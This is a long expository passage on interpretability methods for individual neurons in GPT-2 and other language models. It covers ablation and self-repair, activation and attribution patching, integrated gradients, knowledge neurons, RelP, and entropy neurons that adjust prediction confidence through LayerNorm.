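With 500 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.01 between tokens in the same text, the variance of the average change is about 6 times what it would be if tokens were independent, so the true confidence interval is 2.4 times as wide. To account for this correlation, a researcher resamples whole texts with replacement, drawing as many as the original sample contains, and recomputes the average change. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

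Researchers should choose neurons on one set of texts and test them on another, because a neuron can rank near the top partly by luck. Huang did this for attention heads. Ablating the five heads that mattered most on one half of the copying examples lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on the other half. Ablating random heads lowered it by 0.029 on average, and random heads from the same layers by 0.051. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five. But it was unclear whether these heads mattered more for copying than for addition (p = 0.078), and the evidence for a difference was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

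### Damage that the model hides

A small effect can also be misleading, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for what an ablation removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this when ablating components of a model as it recalled facts. The result was surprising because nothing in training rewards a model for compensating for ablations.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 Small. They compare the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

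self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred after ablating many of the heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

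They identified two causes. One is LayerNorm. Ablating a component often makes the residual stream shorter, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks LayerNorm's divisor by 2%. The logit then falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, which looks like substantial repair even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They therefore recommend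 either holding LayerNorm fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

The other cause is that ablating a head also removes later responses that counteracted it. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also stops the response, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed from text to text. No neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

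In GPT-2 Small, only LayerNorm can compensate for the loss of a layer 11 neuron, since no head or neuron comes later. A neuron in layer 0 has eleven layers after it that might respond to its removal.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that, in the cases they studied, later components were already responding to the ablated neuron in the intact model, and that ablation only makes this visible. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that other components step in when one fails.

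They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". The team called these the core and set them to a range of strengths, or doses:

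a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. The team used doses of +1, +½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7, the last three of which go beyond a complete swap.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, though the researcher doesn't choose them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2.5 and Δ is −3. Setting it to zero is a dose of 2 × (2.5 − 0)/(−3), or −1.67. Zero ablation therefore makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than the false statement does, rather than removing its signal. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation, which is usually near the midpoint, but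 if the two activations are nearly equal, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose. In their data, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

At each dose, the team measured how much certain later components contributed to the right answer. They had chosen these components in advance because their output weights favoured or suppressed words to do with truth. If a component switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise past some dose. If it always responds in proportion to the core, its contribution should follow a straight line:

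contribution = own + γ × λ

In 68 of 81 cases the slope γ was reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to the doses +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, and the team calls these components counterweights. A counterweight with γ = −1 and no contribution of its own lowers the score of the right answer by 1 in the intact model and contributes nothing at a dose of 0. A researcher could easily mistake this increase of 1 for repair, but the component has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

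The team also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using the well-studied circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they changed two heads in layer 9, seven of the ten later heads responded linearly, all offsetting the change. They didn't test any of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons.

The evidence is good for doses between +1 and −1. Outside that range the responses level off. The half doses lie between fitted points, so they show that the response is smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve. The team tested the larger models on only one task and chose the components for their readable output weights, so the proportion of counterweights may be unusual. The results also don't rule out components that are idle in the intact model and switch on after an ablation. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution here, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two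 figures are compatible because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way deleting it does.

Whichever account is right, the change in the logit after an ablation combines the loss of the neuron's own contribution with the loss of any opposing effects it triggered in other components. The dose study mainly changes what a researcher should infer about those other components, because a neuron that appears to compensate after an ablation may not be a backup.

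### Interpreting small and large effects

A null result shows only that ablating the neuron with this replacement, on this text and with the rest of the model intact, didn't change the reported number by more than the confidence interval allows. It is better stated as a bound. If the interval for the average change in loss runs from −0.001 to 0.001 nats, the result rules out a neuron that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats or more on over 1% of tokens and has no effect elsewhere, but not one that lowers it by a full nat on one token in 2,000. A null result also doesn't rule out a function that near-duplicates share or that later layers compensate for. Before concluding that a neuron does nothing, a researcher should look at the absolute changes, ablate its near-duplicates along with it, and confirm that the code changed the right activation.

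A large effect shows that the model's predictions depend on the neuron's activation staying close to its usual values. If the effect is much larger with zero ablation than with mean ablation, most of it may come from removing the neuron's constant average output. If the effect remains with other replacement values and, on new texts, is larger than the effect of ablating neurons of similar size and activity, the neuron is important to the model, but its label could still be wrong. Evidence for the label has to come from which predictions get worse. For example, ablating a neuron that supposedly helps to predict years should hurt predictions of years much more than other predictions, and more than ablating the matched neurons does.

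## Tracing a particular prediction to neurons

Ablating a neuron over a large text shows whether the model relies on it somewhere. Explaining a single prediction is harder, because any of 36,864 neurons could be responsible and most have no reliable label. Researchers usually use activation patching. They choose two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different predictions, and record the model's activations on the first. Then they run the model on the second prompt, replacing one activation with its recorded value from the first. If the prediction moves toward the one for the first prompt, that activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

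### The " an" neuron

In 2023, the winning team at a mechanistic interpretability hackathon used activation patching to study how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has not produced yet. The team could not find a prompt that made GPT-2 Small rank " an" first, so they used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers with 5,120 neurons each.

Their prompt began "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear." A second sentence stopped partway, at "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. (Without the first sentence, it preferred continuations such as "picked up".) With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicted " a". The team then ran the lemon prompt, restored activations from the apple prompt, and measured

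recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

where D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for " an".

They first restored one layer at a time, and the MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Because the layer 0 MLP matters on almost any prompt, they concentrated on layer 31 and restored its neurons one by one. Restoring neuron 31.892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, while restoring the whole layer recovered 49%. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had almost no net effect, either because they were irrelevant to this prediction or because their contributions cancelled.

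Restoring a neuron tests whether its value is enough to bring the prediction back when everything else reflects the lemon prompt, while removing it from the apple prompt tests whether the prediction depends on it when everything else is intact. A 50% recovery in the first test therefore doesn't imply a 50% loss in the second. If later layers respond fully to either of two neurons, for example, restoring one may recover nearly all of the prediction, while removing one barely changes it.

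Patching also doesn't show whether the neuron raises the logit of " an" or lowers the logit of " a", since either would raise D. The team therefore looked at the neuron's output weights. Their dot product with the embedding of " an" is far higher than with ordinary tokens, and the next highest are with variants such as " An" and "an". No other neuron in the model matches " an" as closely. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the neuron directly raises the logit of " an".

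The last check used about 10 million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often the model ranked " an" first, and at the highest activations it always did. The model ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred about 12,000 times, which helps explain why prompts that made the model predict " an" were so hard to find.

This is unusually good evidence for a label, because the intervention, the weights and the activations all support it. But the team patched only one pair of prompts and did not report ablating the neuron on ordinary text, so it is unclear how much the model relies on it there. This was also a favourable case. A search of the weights for a " though" neuron found 28.1921, which also raises " however", and its activation tracked predictions of " though" much less closely.

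### Gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small

Three years earlier, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had patched single units of GPT-2 Small in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied how GPT-2 models link professions to gender. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a unit's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set only that unit to the value it has for "man".

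They called these units neurons, but the units are coordinates of the model's hidden states, 768 per layer, not MLP neurons. Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, patching the top 4% of coordinates in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as patching all of them. More than half of that 4% came from the word embeddings and the first layer. This is partly true by definition, because patching every coordinate of a word's initial vector amounts to changing the word.

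When Vig and colleagues patched the coordinates one at a time, the effects added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the units work synergistically, but the choice of measure could produce most of this gap. Suppose 100 coordinates each raise the ratio by 4%, whatever the others do. Their separate effects add up to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.04¹⁰⁰, for a joint effect of 49.5. When effects multiply, it is better to compare changes in the logarithm of the ratio, which add up if the units are independent. The team reports that its results hold with other measures of bias, including one based on logarithms, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

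The measure also mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of English. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have no bias by the team's definition, but its total effect would still be 12.1 if it responded to "man" in the same way.

### Years in GPT-2 Small

A later study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), did trace a prediction to MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small. It used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. On 10,000 such sentences, the model's total probability for valid years exceeded its total for invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average.

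For the alternative prompt, they changed the start year's last two digits to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, including many wrong answers. They used path patching, which changes only what a component sends along one chosen route, to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for the behaviour. The circuit consists of the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and a few attention heads that carry the start year forward. The gap was still 72.7 points when everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompt, but it fell to −36.6 when only the circuit received it.

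Within layer 10, the researchers patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons to the logits. Most had almost no effect. Even the most important ones did not compute "greater than" individually, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed vector of output weights. Each neuron therefore favours the same years for every start year, more or less strongly, or does the reverse if its activation turns negative. The correct set of years changes with the start year, but several neurons can produce it together, as in this invented example with three possible end years.

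| Start year | Neuron A, raises 32 | Neuron B, raises 33 | Neuron C, raises 34 | Years raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | on | on | on | 32, 33, 34 |
| 32 | off | on | on | 33, 34 |
| 33 | off | off | on | 34 |

The real neurons are less tidy, but the summed contributions of the top ten roughly produced the right pattern, and adding more neurons sharpened it. It would be wrong to call any one of them "the greater-than neuron", even though removing it might hurt performance on the task.

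GPT-2 Small also uses this circuit on prompts where it produces the wrong answer. If a war lasted from one year BC to a later year BC, the end year should be a smaller number, but the model predicts a larger one. Describing these neurons as comparing dates would therefore overstate what the model does.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching every neuron of GPT-2 Small separately at every token of a 12-token prompt takes 442,368 runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

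estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here m is the number to be explained, such as a difference between two logits. The neuron's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the other. The derivative ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives this derivative for every neuron at once.

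The estimate assumes that m changes at the same rate from a to a′. If only two tokens are possible and a neuron with an activation of 6 provides the right token's entire lead of 6 logits, the token's probability is 0.998. Setting the neuron to zero lowers that probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the slope of the probability at an activation of 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.015. A researcher who ranked neurons by this estimate would miss the most important one.

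*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and small changes barely shift that weight, much as in the example above. The other is cancellation, where a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can hide the net effect. The paper recommends setting aside the components with high estimates and actually patching random subsets of the rest, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

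Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the errors to their source. To a first approximation, the error for a neuron is

error ≈ ½ (a′ − a)² × ∂²m/∂a²

The second derivative, or curvature, measures how much the slope changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang found that it comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the neuron's own GELU curve. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

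They propose dividing the size of this error term by the size of the estimate, and distrusting the estimate when the ratio is near 1 or higher. In the two-token example the ratio is about 3, so the estimate is unreliable by this test. Adding the correction helps little there, raising the estimated drop only from 0.015 to 0.059. For large changes like this one, Zhang and Wang split the move from a to a′ into several smaller steps and correct each one.

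### Integrated gradients

Another remedy is to average the gradient over the whole path between two activations. With a₀ as the starting value, often zero or the activation on another prompt, the integrated-gradients score is

score = (a − a₀) × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂a at a₀ + α(a − a₀)) dα

Researchers approximate the integral with an average over perhaps 10 or 20 points. In the two-token example with a₀ = 0, the exact integral equals the true drop of 0.498.

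This agreement follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only one neuron moves along the path, the score equals m(a) − m(a₀), which is exactly the effect of ablating the neuron to a₀. But computing the score this way takes more work than the ablation. Integrated gradients save time only when many neurons move together, because one set of backward runs then scores them all. In that case, the scores divide up the neurons' joint effect.

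A neuron's joint score can differ greatly from the effect of ablating it alone. Suppose that two duplicate neurons each add 6 to the right token's lead. Moving both contributions from zero to 6 raises the token's probability from 0.5 to almost 1, and each neuron gets half the credit, about 0.25. Removing just one lowers the probability by only 0.0025. The score is a reasonable measure of what the pair does, but it overstates the effect of ablating one neuron by a factor of about 100.

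### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of integrated gradients on MLP neurons is in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT-base has as many MLP neurons as GPT-2 Small. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they wrote several prompts with the answer missing and scored every neuron by integrated gradients from zero to its actual activation, using the probability of the right answer as m.

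For each prompt, the researchers kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only the neurons that passed this test for most of the fact's prompts, expecting this to remove neurons that responded to a prompt's wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is weak evidence about how BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the share of prompts required until it was between 2 and 5.

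Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most active neurons instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%, but this is a weak comparison because those neurons were largely the same for every fact and so were unlikely to be specific to any one. The neurons in the main test were also selected using a score that estimates how much probability a neuron adds to the right answer, so the 29% drop is close to the effect they were selected for.

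Other evidence is needed to show that the neurons are specific to facts. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09. This suggests that some of the neurons respond more to the relation "capital of" than to Ireland or Dublin. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web passages that mentioned both parts of the fact and 0.019 on those that mentioned only the first part. But the team hid the answer in the passages with both parts and random words in the others, so a neuron that activates whenever the missing word should be a city could produce the same gap.

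The paper's formula varies one neuron at a time, but the reported running time suggests that the program did not. Scoring 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 points each and nine prompts, would take 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, yet the team reported 13.3 seconds. The program presumably scaled many neurons together. If so, the scores are joint ones and may not match the effects of ablating single neurons. The results also cover only BERT. A test of knowledge neurons in GPT-2 Small followed in 2026.

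### RelP: freezing the nonlinear parts

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take a different approach. They keep attribution patching's formula but compute the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, in which they treat three quantities as constants:

- Φ(z) in GELU(z) = z Φ(z), so that each neuron multiplies its input by a fixed number
- the divisor in LayerNorm
- the attention weights

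When these are fixed at their values for the prompt, the model's output is a linear function of its activations, so one backward run is enough. This copy of the model gives the same output as the original on that prompt but has smoother gradients.

On 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, estimates for whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large had a correlation with real patching of 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. In the same test on GPT-2 Small, RelP did visibly better on the first MLP layer, where ordinary gradients are unreliable. These tests added up each layer's effects, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

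Because RelP freezes the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor, its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing them. It would miss the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found weakening attention heads, for example. A low RelP score is therefore no evidence that a neuron that acts through either quantity is unimportant.

### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder features

The scoring method affects which units seem to explain a model best. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed earlier work in comparing neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Results like this have been a major reason researchers prefer features to neurons.

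Arora and colleagues point out that such comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons", and not the activations inside the MLP. They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". There were four sentence types, each with 300 pairs for choosing the units and 40 for testing them. The team kept the highest-scoring units, set the others of the same kind to their average activations, and measured

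faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and m_none is its value with every unit of that kind set to its average. A faithful circuit scores close to 1. The reverse test, ablating only the chosen units, should bring the score close to 0, or else other units can do the same job.

Switching from MLP outputs to activations closed most of the gap with the features. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching features trained on the MLP's output. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, although the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Activations also did better than outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

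This is strong evidence that earlier work underrated neurons, but the test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves the attention layers in place, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism for agreement. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and a different set of prompts may yield a different circuit. Small circuits can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues added the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. Llama's MLPs also have a gate that GPT-2's lack, which they think may make neurons more selective, so GPT-2 Small might do worse on the same comparison.

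They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question, and the team sorted 23 with clear labels into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, 23.8079, alone made the state the top answer in most of 50 such questions. The 23 neurons were a hand-picked minority, but the steering results support the labels for every group except "state", which did not change the answer as expected.

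### Units that cut across neurons

A small circuit of neurons could still divide the model's computation in the wrong places. If one mechanism uses parts of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many mechanisms, listing the neurons won't separate the mechanisms. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

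W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction in its output, u_c. A neuron's row of W_in is a special case in which u_c is zero everywhere except at that neuron. In general, a piece can spread over as many neurons as necessary. Training favours pieces that are rarely needed, and it requires that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the prediction unchanged, even when the combination is chosen to change it the most.

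They applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, whose MLP layers are as wide as GPT-2 Small's. It yielded 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needed about 205 at a typical token. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features. Making more pieces available did not increase the number used, whereas larger transcoders tend to split one feature into several narrower ones.

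The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unneeded pieces can also change the predictions substantially. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Braun and colleagues mainly compare their pieces with transcoders, so it is unclear whether the pieces would explain a prediction better than neurons chosen by RelP.

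The closest comparison between neurons and learned features in GPT-2 Small is on the greater-than task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder trained on the model. Its 589,824 features, 16 for every neuron, imitate the MLP in their own layer and all later ones. The researchers chose features for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and changed the start year to see how the features responded.

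Some features promoted larger numbers, as expected. One of the most influential favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, while another contributed only when the start year was 11. Others favoured even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of five, and one promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire calls the overall results somewhat less clean than those from neurons. Choosing features on a single prompt probably explains part of this, since Hanna and colleagues chose their neurons using many start years.

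A single feature is also no better than a single neuron at computing "greater than". In Goodfire's analysis, a feature's activation scales a fixed vector of effects on the logits, just as a neuron's does, so each feature favours the same years whatever the start year. An explanation using either neurons or features therefore has to describe how several of them combine.

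## Last-layer neurons that set the model's confidence

A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, change how confident the prediction is while barely changing which token ranks first. They do this mostly through the final LayerNorm's divisor. Direct logit attribution and RelP hold that divisor fixed, so they measure only how much a last-layer neuron pushes each token up or down. Entropy neurons look useless by this measure because they push no token much more than any other.

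### Large weights with almost no direct effect

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually large output weights that did not strongly favour any particular set of tokens. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not intervene on them to check. The guess is a little odd, since every MLP layer already has a bias vector that adds a constant.

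Gurnee and colleagues independently found such a neuron in a retrained GPT-2 Medium. They were examining the neurons with the largest weights, which they expected to be important because of weight decay. Most of these responded to the token that marks the start of a text, but neuron 23.945, in the last layer, was different. It had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. A last-layer neuron can affect only the logits, so it was puzzling that its weights had stayed so large during training.

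They suspected that the neuron worked through the final LayerNorm, and tested this by fixing its activation at a series of values. At higher values, LayerNorm's divisor grew sharply and the prediction's entropy rose, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. Neuron 22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886), had the reverse effect. A retrained GPT-2 Small contained an even more extreme pair.

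The comparison group was 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding the 10% with the largest weights, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the size of the neuron's weights. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that forcing a neuron to high values doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation even lowered the entropy.

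### Six neurons in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues studied how these neurons work on ordinary text, using OpenAI's original GPT-2 Small. To find candidates in the last layer, they computed

LogitVar = variance, over all vocabulary tokens t, of cos(u_t, w_out)

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector. A low value means that the neuron moves all the logits by roughly the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of w_out, so they separately required large output weights. Six neurons stood out on both counts: 11.584, 11.1611, 11.2123, 11.2378, 11.2870 and 11.2910. (Balogh's 2026 account of the last layer names five of the same six and describes them quite differently.)

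### How a longer residual stream lowers confidence

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length after centring, so a neuron that makes the stream longer shrinks everything else in it. If the vector the neuron adds points in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, the neuron affects the logits only through this shrinking.

Suppose the unembedding reads a part of the stream with length 8 and ignores a part with length 6. The two parts are at right angles, so the whole stream has length √(8² + 6²) = 10. If an entropy neuron adds 9 to the length of the ignored part, the whole stream's length becomes √(8² + 15²) = 17, and every logit shrinks to 10/17 of its former value.

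| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 17 |
| Logits of A, B, C | 4, 2, 1 | 2.35, 1.18, 0.59 |
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.12 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Loss if A comes next | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Loss if B comes next | 2.17 | 1.57 |

Token A still ranks first, but with lower probability. In GPT-2, the shrinking is not perfectly uniform because LayerNorm adds its learned constant β after dividing. The ranking can therefore change a little.

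A neuron can also shorten the stream. With x for the centred stream, a for the activation and w for the output weights,

new length² = ‖x‖² + 2a (x · w) + a² ‖w‖²

If x · w is positive, a higher activation always lengthens the stream. If it is negative, a small activation shortens the stream and makes the prediction more confident, while a large enough one lengthens it. This might explain why raising the activation of 23.945 sometimes lowered entropy. The formula also suggests why the weights have to be large. When w is at right angles to the stream, adding a vector a tenth as long as the stream lengthens it by only 0.5%.

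### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

The unembedding has far more outputs than inputs, so it could use all 768 directions of the stream. To check whether it does, Stolfo and colleagues first centred it, so that a direction that raises every logit equally counts as having no effect. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which finds 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, a measure of how much the logits change when the stream moves one unit in that direction. The values fall sharply to nearly zero around index 755, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the prediction. All six neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

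The team then computed ρ for every neuron in the last layer. This is the length of the part of w_out that lies in the bottom 12 directions, divided by the length of w_out. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The neurons with the highest ρ also acted most through LayerNorm.

The team suspects that training leaves directions unused because dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This supports the idea, but the evidence comes from only two training runs and concerns the unembedding rather than the neurons themselves.

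### Total effect and direct effect

To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated it on 25,600 tokens of C4, a public collection of web text, and computed the loss in two ways:

total effect = average of |loss after ablation − original loss|

direct effect = the same average, with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value

share through LayerNorm = 1 − direct effect / total effect

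In the example above, switching the neuron off changes the loss by 0.22 when A comes next. With the divisor held at its original value, the loss doesn't change, so the whole effect goes through LayerNorm. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, roughly 80% of the effect went through LayerNorm.

The small direct effects are not surprising, because the team had chosen neurons that move all logits about equally. The total effects are more informative, because they were not small. However, the random neurons were not matched for weight size or firing rate, so the comparison doesn't show that the six matter more than other neurons of their size. The share is also not a true percentage, because it can be negative. If the direct route alone would raise the loss by 0.3 and the LayerNorm route lowers it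 by 0.2, the total is 0.1 and the share is −2.

LayerNorm also matters for components larger than neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests direct logit attribution on GPT-2 Small's attention heads. With LayerNorm's divisor held fixed, estimates of the heads' effects on the correct token's logit were off by 49% of the average true effect.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

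To test whether these neurons help, Stolfo and colleagues clipped 11.2378, one of the strongest of the six, to its mean wherever its activation was higher, and examined the effect on individual tokens. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented very high losses where it was confidently wrong. In one C4 passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

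They call this hedging. In the three-token example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.22 when A is right and lowers it by 0.60 when B is. If one of those two always comes next, the neuron lowers the average loss only when A is right less than 73% of the time. Without the neuron, the model gave A a probability of 84%, so hedging helps only if the model would otherwise be clearly overconfident.

The pattern is weaker evidence for hedging than it looks, because anything that flattens predictions, such as dividing every logit by the same constant greater than 1, will raise the loss on confident correct answers and lower it on confident wrong ones. A better test would choose a constant that raises average entropy by as much as the neuron does, then compare the losses. If the neuron gives the lower loss, it must be more active when the model is likely to be wrong. Without such a test, it is unclear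 whether 11.2378 responds to likely mistakes or just lowers the model's confidence in general.

### What happens when a text repeats itself

Some evidence about when these neurons are active comes from repeated text, where language models are most confident. Induction heads are attention heads that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from C4, added a second copy after each one, and ran GPT-2 Small on the result. Loss and entropy fell in the second copy, as expected, and the average activations of four of the six neurons (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910) changed substantially.

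The team then clipped each neuron to its first-copy average during the second copy. Clipping 11.2378 cut entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised entropy slightly, so these two make the model a little more confident when text repeats. The hedging description therefore doesn't fit all six neurons.

The 70% reduction is relative to an entropy that was already low. The setting also can't show that hedging is useful, because the second copy always matches the first, so lower confidence almost always makes the predictions worse. In ordinary text, repetitions end, and a model that keeps copying will then be wrong. The team therefore repeated the test on 1,000 C4 passages in which a string of six tokens occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it cut entropy by at most 20%.

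In these passages, 11.2870 also raised entropy. It is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, where lower confidence makes sense because the repetition may not continue. For example, after a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may introduce someone else.

The team also tested whether induction heads control these neurons by disabling heads, making them attend only to the first token. Disabling head 1 of layer 5 (L5H1) lowered the average activation of 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling L5H5 or L6H9, two other induction heads, made little difference alone, but disabling both along with L5H1 brought the neuron's activation close to its first-copy level. Disabling comparison heads from layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

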